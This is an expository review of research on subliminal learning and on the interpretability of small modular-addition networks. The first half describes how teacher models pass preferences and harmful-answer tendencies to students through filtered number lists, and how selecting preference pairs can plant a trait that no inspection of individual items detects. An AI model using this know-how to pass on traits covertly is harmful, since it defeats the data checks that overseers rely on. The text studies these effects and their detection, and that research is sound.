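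### From owls to harmful answers

Cloud and colleagues used a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, to tell a model from the GPT-4.1 family that it loved owls. They then asked it to continue short lists of numbers, and a program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. Next they fine-tuned the original model, without the owl prompt, on the remaining answers. Finally, they asked this fine-tuned model, the student, in many different ways what its favourite animal was.

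The paper appeared in Nature in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for students of a teacher with no favourite. Training on number lists alone therefore does not make a model talk about owls.

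Another control used students based on a different model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on GPT-4.1 nano but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers contained hints about owls that any capable model could pick up, they should have affected Qwen2.5 too. Numbers from GPT-4.1 did affect students based on GPT-4o, and vice versa, probably because OpenAI had trained both models from the same earlier version.

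The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step solutions to maths problems. When the teacher tended to give harmful answers, its students gave some too, even though Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists. The same happened with the maths solutions, although they kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of the trait. Students of well-behaved teachers did not change in this way.

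Skills can also pass from one model to another. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a model trained to count letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. A second copy of the original model became better at counting letters after training on those answers. A control model trained on answers from a model without the letter-counting training stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6 per cent.

### Digits learned from noise

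Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, repeated this experiment with a network of 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and 16 outputs. Ten of the outputs stand for the digits 0 to 9, and the other six have no meaning. The researchers trained a teacher to recognise digits using only the ten digit outputs. They then trained a student with the same random starting weights to reproduce the teacher's six meaningless outputs on 102,400 images of random noise. The student recognised digits nearly as well as the teacher, without having been trained on any digits.

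Matching the six extra outputs does not change the weights that lead to the ten digit outputs. The student's improvement must therefore come from changes to the weights between the pixels and the hidden units, which both sets of outputs share.

The network with two weights from the first section can show how this happens if it gets a second output:

first output = b · max(0, a·x)

second output = c · max(0, a·x)

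Both networks start with a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0.5. The teacher takes one training step on its first output, with input 1 and target 1. As before, a rises to 1.05 and b to 0.6, while c stays at 0.5.

The student trains only on the second output, using x = 2, an input the teacher never trained on. For this input, the teacher's second output is 0.5 × 1.05 × 2 = 1.05, and the student's is 1. The student's error changes with its output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 1.05) = −0.1. The output changes with a at a rate of c·x = 1 and with c at a rate of a·x = 2. With a step size of 0.1, a therefore rises by 0.01 and c by 0.02. On input 1, the student's first output rises from 0.5 to 0.505, closer to the teacher's target of 1, although the student never trained on that output or target.

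### One small step

Cloud and colleagues proved that this works in general for a small enough step. Let Δ be the list of changes that training made to the teacher's parameters, which is (0.05, 0.1, 0) in the example. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the student's outputs change with its parameters, with a row for each output it trains on and a column for each parameter. In the example, J is the single row (1, 0, 2). Because teacher and student started from the same point, the gap between their outputs is approximately

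teacher's output − student's output ≈ J·Δ

Gradient descent on the squared error multiplies this gap by the rates in J and by twice the step size η:

student's step ≈ 2η · Jᵀ·J·Δ

Here Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The dot product compares the directions of the two steps by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It is negative only if the angle between the steps is more than 90 degrees.

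Δ · (student's step) ≈ 2η · Δᵀ·Jᵀ·J·Δ = 2η · ‖J·Δ‖²

The last factor is the squared length of J·Δ, which cannot be negative. In the example, J·Δ is 0.05, so the formula gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.05² = 0.0005. Multiplying the two steps directly also gives 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, since a is the only weight that changed in both.

The derivation holds for any inputs, including noise or number lists. If the teacher took a gradient descent step that reduced some error, a small student step whose dot product with the teacher's step is positive also reduces that error. The error could be how rarely the model names owls.

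The shared start matters because without it the gap between the outputs is no longer J·Δ. If the student starts with c = −0.5, its second output is −1 and has to rise to 1.05. The step therefore lowers a from 1 to 0.59, and the first output falls from 0.5 to about 0.30, away from the teacher's target. If the student starts with c = 0.4 instead, a rises to 1.04. Only a shared start guarantees that the step does not move the student in the wrong direction.

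### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem covers one step, but real training takes thousands. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will still agree with the teacher's, but argues that they do in the digit experiment. When Zhang and Chen increased the teacher's step size, the student improved at first, then got worse once the teacher had moved too far from the starting point for the approximation to hold.

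The dot product can also be zero, which happens when the teacher's changes don't affect the outputs that the student copies. To test this, Zhang and Chen trained networks on both digits and pictures of clothes, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student copied only the teacher's digit outputs, on pictures of digits. In a very narrow network with four hidden units, the student made the trouser mistake about 41 per cent as often as the teacher. This share fell in wider networks and was close to zero in two convolutional networks, a common type for images. Similarly, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) derives that the effect weakens when a network has far fewer extra outputs than hidden units.

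The theorem does not apply to the main owl experiment. The teacher there differs from the student only by its system prompt, which changes no weights, so Δ is zero. The student is also trained only on the numbers the teacher sampled, without the probabilities behind them. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* treats transfer through sampled numbers as the real puzzle, since transfer is expected when a student copies the full probabilities.

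One proposed explanation is that the prompt acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's internal values, and that the student learns this shift. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested this in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*. When they added such a shift to the teacher directly, they found a close copy of it in the same layer of the student. They found no such copy in students of prompted teachers, although those students acquired the preference at least as strongly. The theorem makes the owl result less mysterious, but nobody has yet derived that result.

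### Wolves and low-rank fine-tuning

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning. It leaves each large table of weights W₀ unchanged and adds the product of two thin tables:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · B·A

B has r columns and A has r rows, where r is called the rank, and α sets the size of the change. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, full fine-tuning adjusts a million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 16,000. The change LoRA makes to the table's output is then always a combination of the same eight directions.

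Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the rank and the system prompt. They fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on 10,000 number lists from a teacher with a favourite animal. The model's default system prompt says that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba. In some runs they replaced this with a prompt saying that it was ChatGPT, created by OpenAI, or left the prompt empty. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9 per cent of its answers. These are the percentages after training on lists from a wolf-loving teacher:

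| Rank | Qwen prompt in training and test | Qwen prompt in training, ChatGPT prompt in test | Qwen prompt in training, empty prompt in test | ChatGPT prompt in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 16.8 | 11.4 | 61.0 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 18.8 | 12.9 | 97.9 |
| 32 | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 | 95.7 |
| 128 | 37.1 | 16.8 | 10.8 | 36.0 |
| 256 | 22.0 | 15.5 | 10.7 | 17.9 |

When the training and test prompts matched, the preference was strongest at a middle rank. It disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights. When the prompts differed, the percentages hardly varied with rank, so the 15 to 20 per cent under the ChatGPT prompt is probably close to how often the model would mention wolves under that prompt without the training. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt at rank 8 mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of answers under that prompt and in 0.9 per cent under the Qwen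 prompt.

Nief and colleagues traced the preference largely to the name "Qwen" in the model's prompt. When they switched the added LoRA weights on only while the model processed that name, most of the preference for cats or eagles remained. When they switched the weights on everywhere else, it largely disappeared. But a name isn't essential. Among students trained and tested with a paragraph of nonsense as their prompt, those with a teacher that preferred eagles mentioned eagles in up to 46 per cent of answers, though students showed no clear preference for wolves.

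Nief and colleagues concluded that the whole effect is a fragile by-product of LoRA. Feng, Springer and colleagues challenged this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (November 2026). They reproduced the rise and fall with rank, but attributed it to using the same step size for every rank, when low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the step size for each rank, the effect was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank increased. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student.

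The fully fine-tuned student mainly needed more data. With 500,000 lists, it acquired the preference strongly, as did students at every rank Feng and colleagues tried. Repeating the same lists worked much less well than adding new ones. Higher-rank students trained on 10,000 lists 40 times ended with a weaker preference than students trained on 25,800 lists twice.

Feng and colleagues reported results for each rank at the step size that produced the strongest preference, leaving out students whose writing had become incoherent. The results therefore show how strong a preference each rank can produce, and an ordinary training run might produce a weaker one. They are still enough to refute the claim that the effect depends on LoRA. They don't affect the findings about prompts, because Feng and colleagues used the same default prompt in training and testing.

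They suggest that a bias towards simple changes explains the result. A student can fit the lists by memorising them, which takes more detail as the number of lists grows, or by making one simple change that makes all of them slightly more likely. Liking cats may be such a change. A low rank leaves less room for memorising, and a large number of different lists gives the student more to memorise. A penalty on large weight changes strengthened the preference too, as this idea predicts. If the idea is right, the number lists are another case of underspecification, in which the training method helps to decide whether a student that fits the lists also likes cats.

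### Teachers and students with different starting weights

Hadley and Gultepe argue that teacher and student must start from the same weights for the preference to pass between them. In their account, a prompt about owls changes the numbers a model generates through accidental connections in its weights, unrelated to the meaning of "owl". Only a student with the same connections can pick up the preference for owls from those numbers.

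To test whether the signal depends on meaningful connections, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If it did, noise should have weakened the signal. Instead, the gain in preference was 1.9 times as large in a small Gemma model from Google and 1.3 times as large in a Llama model from Meta. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry the signal. But they did not try a teacher and a student with different starting weights, so the claim that the two must share starting weights is an inference from their account and from the earlier failures between different models.

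Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did try such pairs. They used Pythia, a family of small language models published in versions that differ in the order of their training data. Other published versions were supposed to differ only in their starting weights, but Tang and colleagues discovered that they did not, so they trained two replacements themselves. They fine-tuned the teachers to favour an animal, trained students on the teachers' number lists, and counted the runs in which a student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did. For models with 160 million parameters, the results were:

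| What teacher and student shared | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even the last row is far from chance. Tang and colleagues counted 5,010 such runs, while randomly reshuffling the results rarely produced more than 586. The effect also passed between Pythia and OLMo models, which have different architectures. But the gains are small, and the medians exclude runs that did not beat every control. In the strongest results between different Pythia models, the student had often trained for so long that its general language ability suffered.

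A shared start is therefore not necessary, and the two papers conflict on that point. The original researchers also seem to have softened their view. Their 2025 summary states that the effect occurs only when teacher and student share a base model, but the press release for the Nature version says "mainly". The DAIR.AI Academy's summary of the Nature version, also called *Subliminal Learning*, reports replications on Gemma and new digit experiments in which the effect passed between networks with different starting weights. These results don't contradict the theorem, which gives a condition under which the student's step cannot point the wrong way but doesn't rule out other ways for a preference to pass on. Hadley and Gultepe's account also still holds in a weaker form, since sharing everything made the effect far stronger.

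Several other disagreements come from differences in setting. Nief and colleagues found no effect under full fine-tuning with 10,000 lists, and Feng and colleagues agree that so few lists produce none. Tang and colleagues found the effect under full fine-tuning, but in a model about forty times smaller. Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers across GPT-4.1 nano's answers sharply reduced the effect, which suggested that the order of the numbers matters. Tang and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random, preserving only how often the teacher used each number, and Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the preference. OLMo students acquired only 5 to 36 per cent, so models seem to differ in how much of the signal the frequencies carry.

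The results for Llama are harder to reconcile. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect in Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, while Hadley and Gultepe report that the same model named the target animal almost every time. Hadley and Gultepe used 30,000 lists instead of 10,000 and searched for good training settings. These differences may explain the conflicting results, but nobody has tested whether they do.

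There is also evidence against a purely accidental link between animals and numbers. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's data changed a student's preference for each of 30 colours, cities or animals. The teacher's favourite gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with the 30 expected by chance. In the other 678, at least one other option gained more. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's preference for green more than for emerald. Related options tended to gain together, and teachers with related favourites tended to change their numbers in similar ways. If the link were close to random, as Hadley and Gultepe propose, we would not expect a lion prompt and a tiger prompt to produce similar numbers.

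Both kinds of link could exist. Models trained on similar text might share a few weak associations between animals and numbers, which would explain the small gains between different models. Accidental connections might add a much stronger signal between copies of the same model. No single experiment has yet separated the two.

### Reading the training data

Cloud and colleagues looked for the hidden traits in the data by asking language models to classify the lists, showing a model many examples in its prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and reading many lists themselves. None of these methods worked reliably. This is unsurprising if the signal consists of small changes in how often certain numbers occur, because an owl-loving teacher and an ordinary one could both have written any particular list. Someone who also had lists from the ordinary model might notice a difference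 by counting the numbers, but the counts alone would not show that the teacher preferred owls.

Feng and colleagues describe another way to pass on a preference, without writing any new data. Researchers start with an existing collection of questions, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They calculate how much a prompt such as "You really love owls" increases a model's leaning towards the preferred answer, and keep the pairs with the largest increase. A student trained on those pairs can come to favour owls, even though no one has altered the answers. The choice of pairs passes on the preference, so a reader who checks the answers one by one will not find it. Lecture slides from MIT (2026) make the same general point, that the effects of a dataset may not be visible in its individual items.

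Data may contain a readable trace of a preference even when a search finds none. In a related experiment, a teacher that favoured, for example, the United Kingdom answered everyday questions, and a language model removed every answer that seemed to hint at the preference. The remaining answers still passed the preference on, even to different models. Feng and colleagues report that later investigators found subtle traces of the preference in these answers, and that people and language models could often identify them. A better filter might therefore remove some of what earlier filters missed in ordinary text, but number lists contain much less that such a filter could detect.

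No filter that looks only at the data can determine whether the number lists are safe to train on, because the effect also depends on the training. The same 25,800 lists from the cat-loving teacher had a large effect at rank 1 and hardly any under full fine-tuning. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* states that no one can yet reliably predict which traits a training run will pass on, and that an effective countermeasure exists but requires knowing the trait in advance. Since the effect is much stronger between copies of the same model, recording which model produced the lists may be more useful than reading them closely.

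Testing the student afterwards can miss the trait as well. The wolf preference appeared in nearly every answer under one prompt but was absent under another. In *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, an earlier post on the work by Feng and colleagues, one student almost never named cats during its first thousand training steps, although the probability it gave to "cat" rose throughout. The usual way of generating answers ignores very unlikely words, so the change did not show in its answers.

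*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that looks for the hidden trait in the weights of a single trained student. The method identified the trait for nearly every student tested, including some traits that had not appeared in the images the researchers generated with the students' help. The traits were simple, such as a favourite animal, and it is not yet clear whether the method would find a more complicated one.

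## A small network that does modular addition

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts four hours ends at 2 o'clock. Adding hours on a clock is modular addition, in which counting starts again after a fixed number called the modulus, here 12. For a modulus p, the numbers run from 0 to p − 1, and (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p.

With a modulus of 113, there are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs. A computer can run a trained network on all of them in seconds and list the answers. Unlike with the pneumonia models, no inputs are left untried, so the list describes the network's behaviour completely.

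But, as with exclusive-or, the list doesn't show how the network computes the answers. A network that had memorised all 12,769 answers would produce the same list as one that had learned a way to add.

### From memorising to adding

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers modulo 113. It has about 227,000 weights, slightly more than the past-tense network. They trained it on 30 per cent of the pairs, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

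The network soon answered every training pair correctly but did poorly on the others, as it would if it had memorised the answers. The researchers kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022, also in small transformers. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) reports that grokking, which some researchers had suspected was unique to transformers, soon turned up in other networks, though on a limited number of tasks.

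A memorised list and a method of addition both fit the training pairs perfectly, so the pairs alone did not determine which one the network learned. Nanda and colleagues attribute the outcome largely to weight decay, which shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each training step. At that rate, a weight that did nothing to reduce the error would halve in about 700 steps. The method of addition needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks did not generalise. With enough training pairs, the delay before generalising disappeared.

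### Turning numbers into angles

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network adds by rotating around a circle. It works in three steps.

1. **Turn each number into an angle.** The number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, where 2π is a full turn and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, the numbers lie in order around the circle, like the hours on a clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which are the coordinates of a point on the circle.
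2. **Add the two angles.** The network cannot read off an angle directly, but it can get the cosine and sine of the sum by multiplying and adding the coordinates it has. With w = 2πk/p:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

3. **Score every candidate answer c.** The network compares the angle of the sum with the angle of c:

score = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

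The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the two angles then differ by a whole number of turns, and it is lower for every other c.

For example, when p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 6, the right answer is 2, since 3 + 6 = 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. The coordinates are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6. The formulas in the second step give (−0.22, 0.97) for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. In the third step, c = 2 scores 1, while its neighbours c = 1 and c = 3 each score about 0.62.

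With a modulus of 113, the numbers are much closer together on the circle, and the best wrong answer scores 0.998. A small error in the network's arithmetic could easily put that answer ahead of the right one. Changing the frequency doesn't help, because it only changes which numbers are neighbours. At k = 14, for example, the answers 8 away from the right one score 0.998.

The network solves this problem by adding the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is next to the right one on one circle is usually far from it on another. For example, the answers 8 away from the right one score 0.998 at k = 14 but −0.99 at k = 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5, and no wrong answer gets more than 2.59.

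### Evidence from interventions

When Nanda and colleagues broke the network's weights down into waves, the five frequencies stood out. The network produces about 1.4 million scores, one for each combination of input pair and candidate answer. A weighted sum of the five score formulas accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a single frequency.

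These good fits don't show that the network uses the fitted functions, as the orbit networks illustrated, so Nanda and colleagues intervened on the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs increased the error substantially, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed everything except the five, the error fell by 70 per cent. They also found ten directions in the hidden units' activity, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Removing those directions raised the error to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

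To see what had happened during the long delay, the researchers measured how well the network did without its five final frequencies, and how well it did with only those, at many points in training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers and the frequencies played no part. From then until about pass 9,400, its ordinary errors on the training and test pairs hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies hurt its performance more and more, so the network was gradually replacing memorised answers with the angle method. Weight decay then removed what was left of the memorised answers, and the test error suddenly fell.

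The mechanism changed over 8,000 passes while the network's test results stayed almost the same. Someone watching only those results would have seen a sudden jump. However, the researchers could track the change only because they already knew which frequencies the finished network used, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that similar networks can do modular addition in another way. They call the method described above the Clock. It relies on attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much to take from each position in the input, to multiply the coordinates of a by those of b. When they fixed the attention so that it no longer depended on the input, the network learned a method they call the Pizza.

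The Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then it takes the midpoint between the points for a and b. Seen from the centre, the midpoint lies in a direction halfway between the two angles, so doubling that direction gives the angle of the sum. The network can double an angle t without multiplying its inputs, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and hidden units of the type max(0, z) can easily produce absolute values. The resulting score is

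|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The second factor is the Clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it is a weakness. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint exactly at the centre, where there is no direction to double, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. These are the scores for 3 + 6 with a modulus of 7:

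| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Pizza, k = 1 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| Pizza, k = 2 | −0.81 | −0.20 | 0.90 | −0.20 | −0.81 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

At k = 1, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite, so the Pizza's scores are close together and a little noise could change the answer. At k = 2, the two numbers are near each other, and the right answer's score is well above the others. This is a second reason for a Pizza network to use several circles.

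Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to distinguish the Pizza method from the Clock method in networks with a modulus of 59. The first compares how the outputs respond to a small change in the point for a and to the same change in the point for b. The responses should match in a Pizza network, because it adds the two points before doing anything else. Their similarity was 99 per cent in a typical Pizza network and 33 per cent in a typical Clock network. The second measures whether the right answer's score depends on the distance between a and b, as it should in a Pizza network but not in a Clock network. A value of 0 means that the score depends only on that distance. The Pizza network had a value of 0.17, and the Clock network had a value of 0.85.

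They also tested the networks with some of the circles deleted. With one circle left, the Pizza network was right on 32.8 per cent of pairs and failed completely at certain distances between a and b. With three circles, it reached 91.4 per cent, while the Clock network reached 100 per cent.

To find out what favours each method, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks, varying how much of the attention was fixed and how much was free. Networks with mostly fixed attention learned the Pizza, and those with mostly free attention learned the Clock, with a fairly sharp switch in between. Wider networks needed freer attention to learn the Clock. The researchers suggest that extra width improves the ordinary layers more than it improves attention. Some networks near the switch may have combined the two methods.

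Only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had their numbers arranged in clear circles. In the others, the numbers formed lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left most of these unexplained. Among networks with two to four layers, between 6 and 12 per cent had clear circles.

### One algorithm or several

The outputs of trained networks differ less than the two formulas suggest. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied a network with fixed attention, the kind that learns the Pizza. Yet the Clock formula accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, and the Pizza formula for 86 per cent. The paper traced this to a weak second wave, at twice the main frequency, in most hidden units. This wave raises the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, where the Pizza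 is weak.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. They compare this to a standard search procedure that programmers can write with different data structures. They name the algorithm after the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of numbers, and only 10 is in both groups.

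This doesn't work directly with 59 or 113 because they are prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. A hidden unit with a given frequency responds to a group of answers that are close together on that frequency's circle. Other frequencies produce other groups, and the right answer is the one the groups have in common.

Their account also explains why a few frequencies are enough. For a modulus n, they proved that m randomly chosen frequencies will do if

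m > (2·ln n − 2·ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer's total exceeds every wrong answer's total by more than δ·m. With n = 113, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, six frequencies are enough. For a modulus 100 times larger, nine are enough. In trained networks, the number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This held for Clock networks, Pizza networks and networks without attention. However, a network with one hidden layer and no trainable step that turns numbers into coordinates learns every available frequency.

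Some of the same researchers later went further, concluding in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) that the Clock doesn't occur in practice. They looked at the values entering the hidden units for one frequency in the two trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had released. In both networks, these values formed a flat disc, as they should if the network adds the points for a and b, whereas the Clock would have produced a circle. Two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation. Tests of this kind also showed almost no difference between free and fixed attention across hundreds of newly trained networks.

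Networks that received the coordinates of a and b side by side, without adding them first, formed a torus (the surface of a ring) instead of a disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues place both shapes in the same family, because one way of flattening the torus gives the disc.

Their theorem provides less support for the conclusion than the measurements do. It assumes that each hidden unit receives the sum of two waves, one depending on *a* and the other on *b*. The Clock needs products of such waves, so the assumption excludes it. The measurements on the released networks are good evidence that the assumption holds for them. But a shared disc doesn't by itself explain why one network still answered every pair correctly with three circles and the other did not.

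Whether the networks share an algorithm thus depends partly on how detailed the description is. "Combine several groups that contain the answer" describes all of them, but it isn't detailed enough to predict the effect of deleting a circle. Some of the competing accounts describe the same computation at different levels, as do the thousands of valid interpretations of one exclusive-or network. The networks without clear circles may also fit the common account, since waves of several frequencies can combine into complicated curves.

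Other researchers have asked why training produces waves. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), one frequency comes to dominate the others within each hidden unit, and which one does depends on how strong each is at the start and how well its waves are aligned. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not produce waves just because they can represent addition. It derives the waves from statistics of the training data, and for other tasks, such as exclusive-or, its method can also predict before training some of the structure a network's weights will have. If this holds up, people could work out part of such a network's mechanism from the examples and the training method, without examining the finished network. So far the analysis covers only small two-layer networks.

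### Explanations that shorten a proof

Running the network on all 12,769 pairs proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. A correct explanation can shorten the proof, because one check can then replace many.

If the network's scores were exactly the sum of the five cosines, they would depend only on how far c is from the right answer, so 113 checks would cover every pair. In the calculation above, the right answer led by at least 5 − 2.59 = 2.41. A real network's scores differ a little from this ideal, but if each is within 1.2 of its ideal value, the right answer still scores highest. Proving that the differences are that small without trying every pair is the hard part.

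Gross, Agrawal and colleagues developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using a different task: finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. This task has 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million. Their small transformers give more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copy the number that gets the most attention.

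They wrote 102 kinds of proof, which use this explanation to different degrees, and applied them to 151 networks. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. These are the averages for three of them:

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
| Check only simpler lists, with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
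| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |

The second proof works because attention averages the inputs, so a network that answers certain simpler lists correctly must also correctly answer lists that mix them. The third proof also uses the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, so a single worst-case assumption can cover all sufficiently small numbers.

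The last column estimates how many numbers one would still need to describe the network if everything the proof assumes about its structure were true. Shorter proofs generally left fewer, which is why Gross and colleagues use proof length to measure understanding. A false explanation can weaken a proof's guarantee but cannot make it false, because the proof has to be valid even if the explanation is wrong, and so must assume the worst wherever the network departs from it. A short proof with a strong guarantee therefore requires an explanation that is both simple and accurate, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for testing these two qualities together.

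Even so, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 99.92 to 70.2 per cent as the proofs got shorter, although the networks had not changed. The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call structureless noise. The table of attention scores is the product of several tables of weights, each of which has a simple pattern plus small irregularities. In the actual networks, the irregularities mostly cancel, but no one has a short explanation of why, so a short proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way. For some proofs, this assumption reduced the guaranteed accuracy to almost zero. Gross and colleagues suspect that often no short explanation exists.

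### What the hidden units compute

Yip and colleagues applied the approach to modular addition and found that earlier work had not explained how the hidden units compute their outputs from their inputs. Nanda and colleagues had described what goes into the units and what comes out. Zhong and colleagues had confirmed, by trying every input, that the units double the angle.

Yip and colleagues found that the units work like a method for estimating the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each unit supplies one rectangle. Its weights set the rectangle's width and its position φ, and the inputs set the height. With w = 2πk/p, the exact area is

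∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full turn. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. The match with the weights is close, since the angle at which each unit affects the output is almost exactly twice the angle at which it responds to the input.

They then used this explanation to calculate upper limits on the rectangle method's error. The computation grows with the number of hidden units instead of the number of input pairs. The limits were between 48 and 70 per cent of the average size of the exact result, while the true errors, found by trying every input, were only 3 to 5 per cent. The limits were this loose because errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and the researchers had no quick way to prove how much. A limit below 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something real, but these limits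 apply only to the rectangle method and do not guarantee that the network's answers are right.

The explanation did not fit every network either. Of 151 networks trained with different random seeds, 100 had hidden units that all used the same main frequency for input and output, as the explanation requires.

The method has also settled a dispute between two groups that had given different explanations of the same networks, which combine permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) tried to turn both explanations into proofs and got no useful guarantee from either. They found structure that both groups had missed and used it to combine the two explanations. For permutations of five objects, the new proof took a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs, and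 it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks tested.

The guarantee was zero for about half of the networks, although all of them were almost perfectly accurate. When Wu and colleagues examined these failures, they found that many of the networks didn't work as the explanation said. Interventions had been less informative. One of the earlier groups had used interventions to support its explanation, but Wu and colleagues got similar results from a network for which that explanation could not be true. But a failed proof is weak evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may be right and the proof poorly constructed.

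Solvers can also prove things about a network without an explanation of how it works, as we will see with the aircraft networks. An explanation could allow a proof to stay short even when there are too many inputs to try. So far, though, proofs based on explanations cover only networks where researchers could try every input.

### What made the network tractable

Nanda and colleagues knew exactly what function the network was supposed to compute, so they could tell when it was right and look for quantities that would help it add. The orbit researchers also knew the governing law, but their networks could predict well without it. With modular addition, Nanda and colleagues could test any proposed mechanism against every output.

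The mathematics needed to understand the network also existed already. Mathematicians have long known that modular addition corresponds to rotation around a circle, and Fourier analysis, the standard way to break a pattern down into waves, is about two centuries old. The mechanism is spread over many thousands of numbers in the network's raw weights, but a few frequencies stand out after a Fourier transform. Someone who didn't think to try one might have studied the weights for a long time without finding the mechanism.

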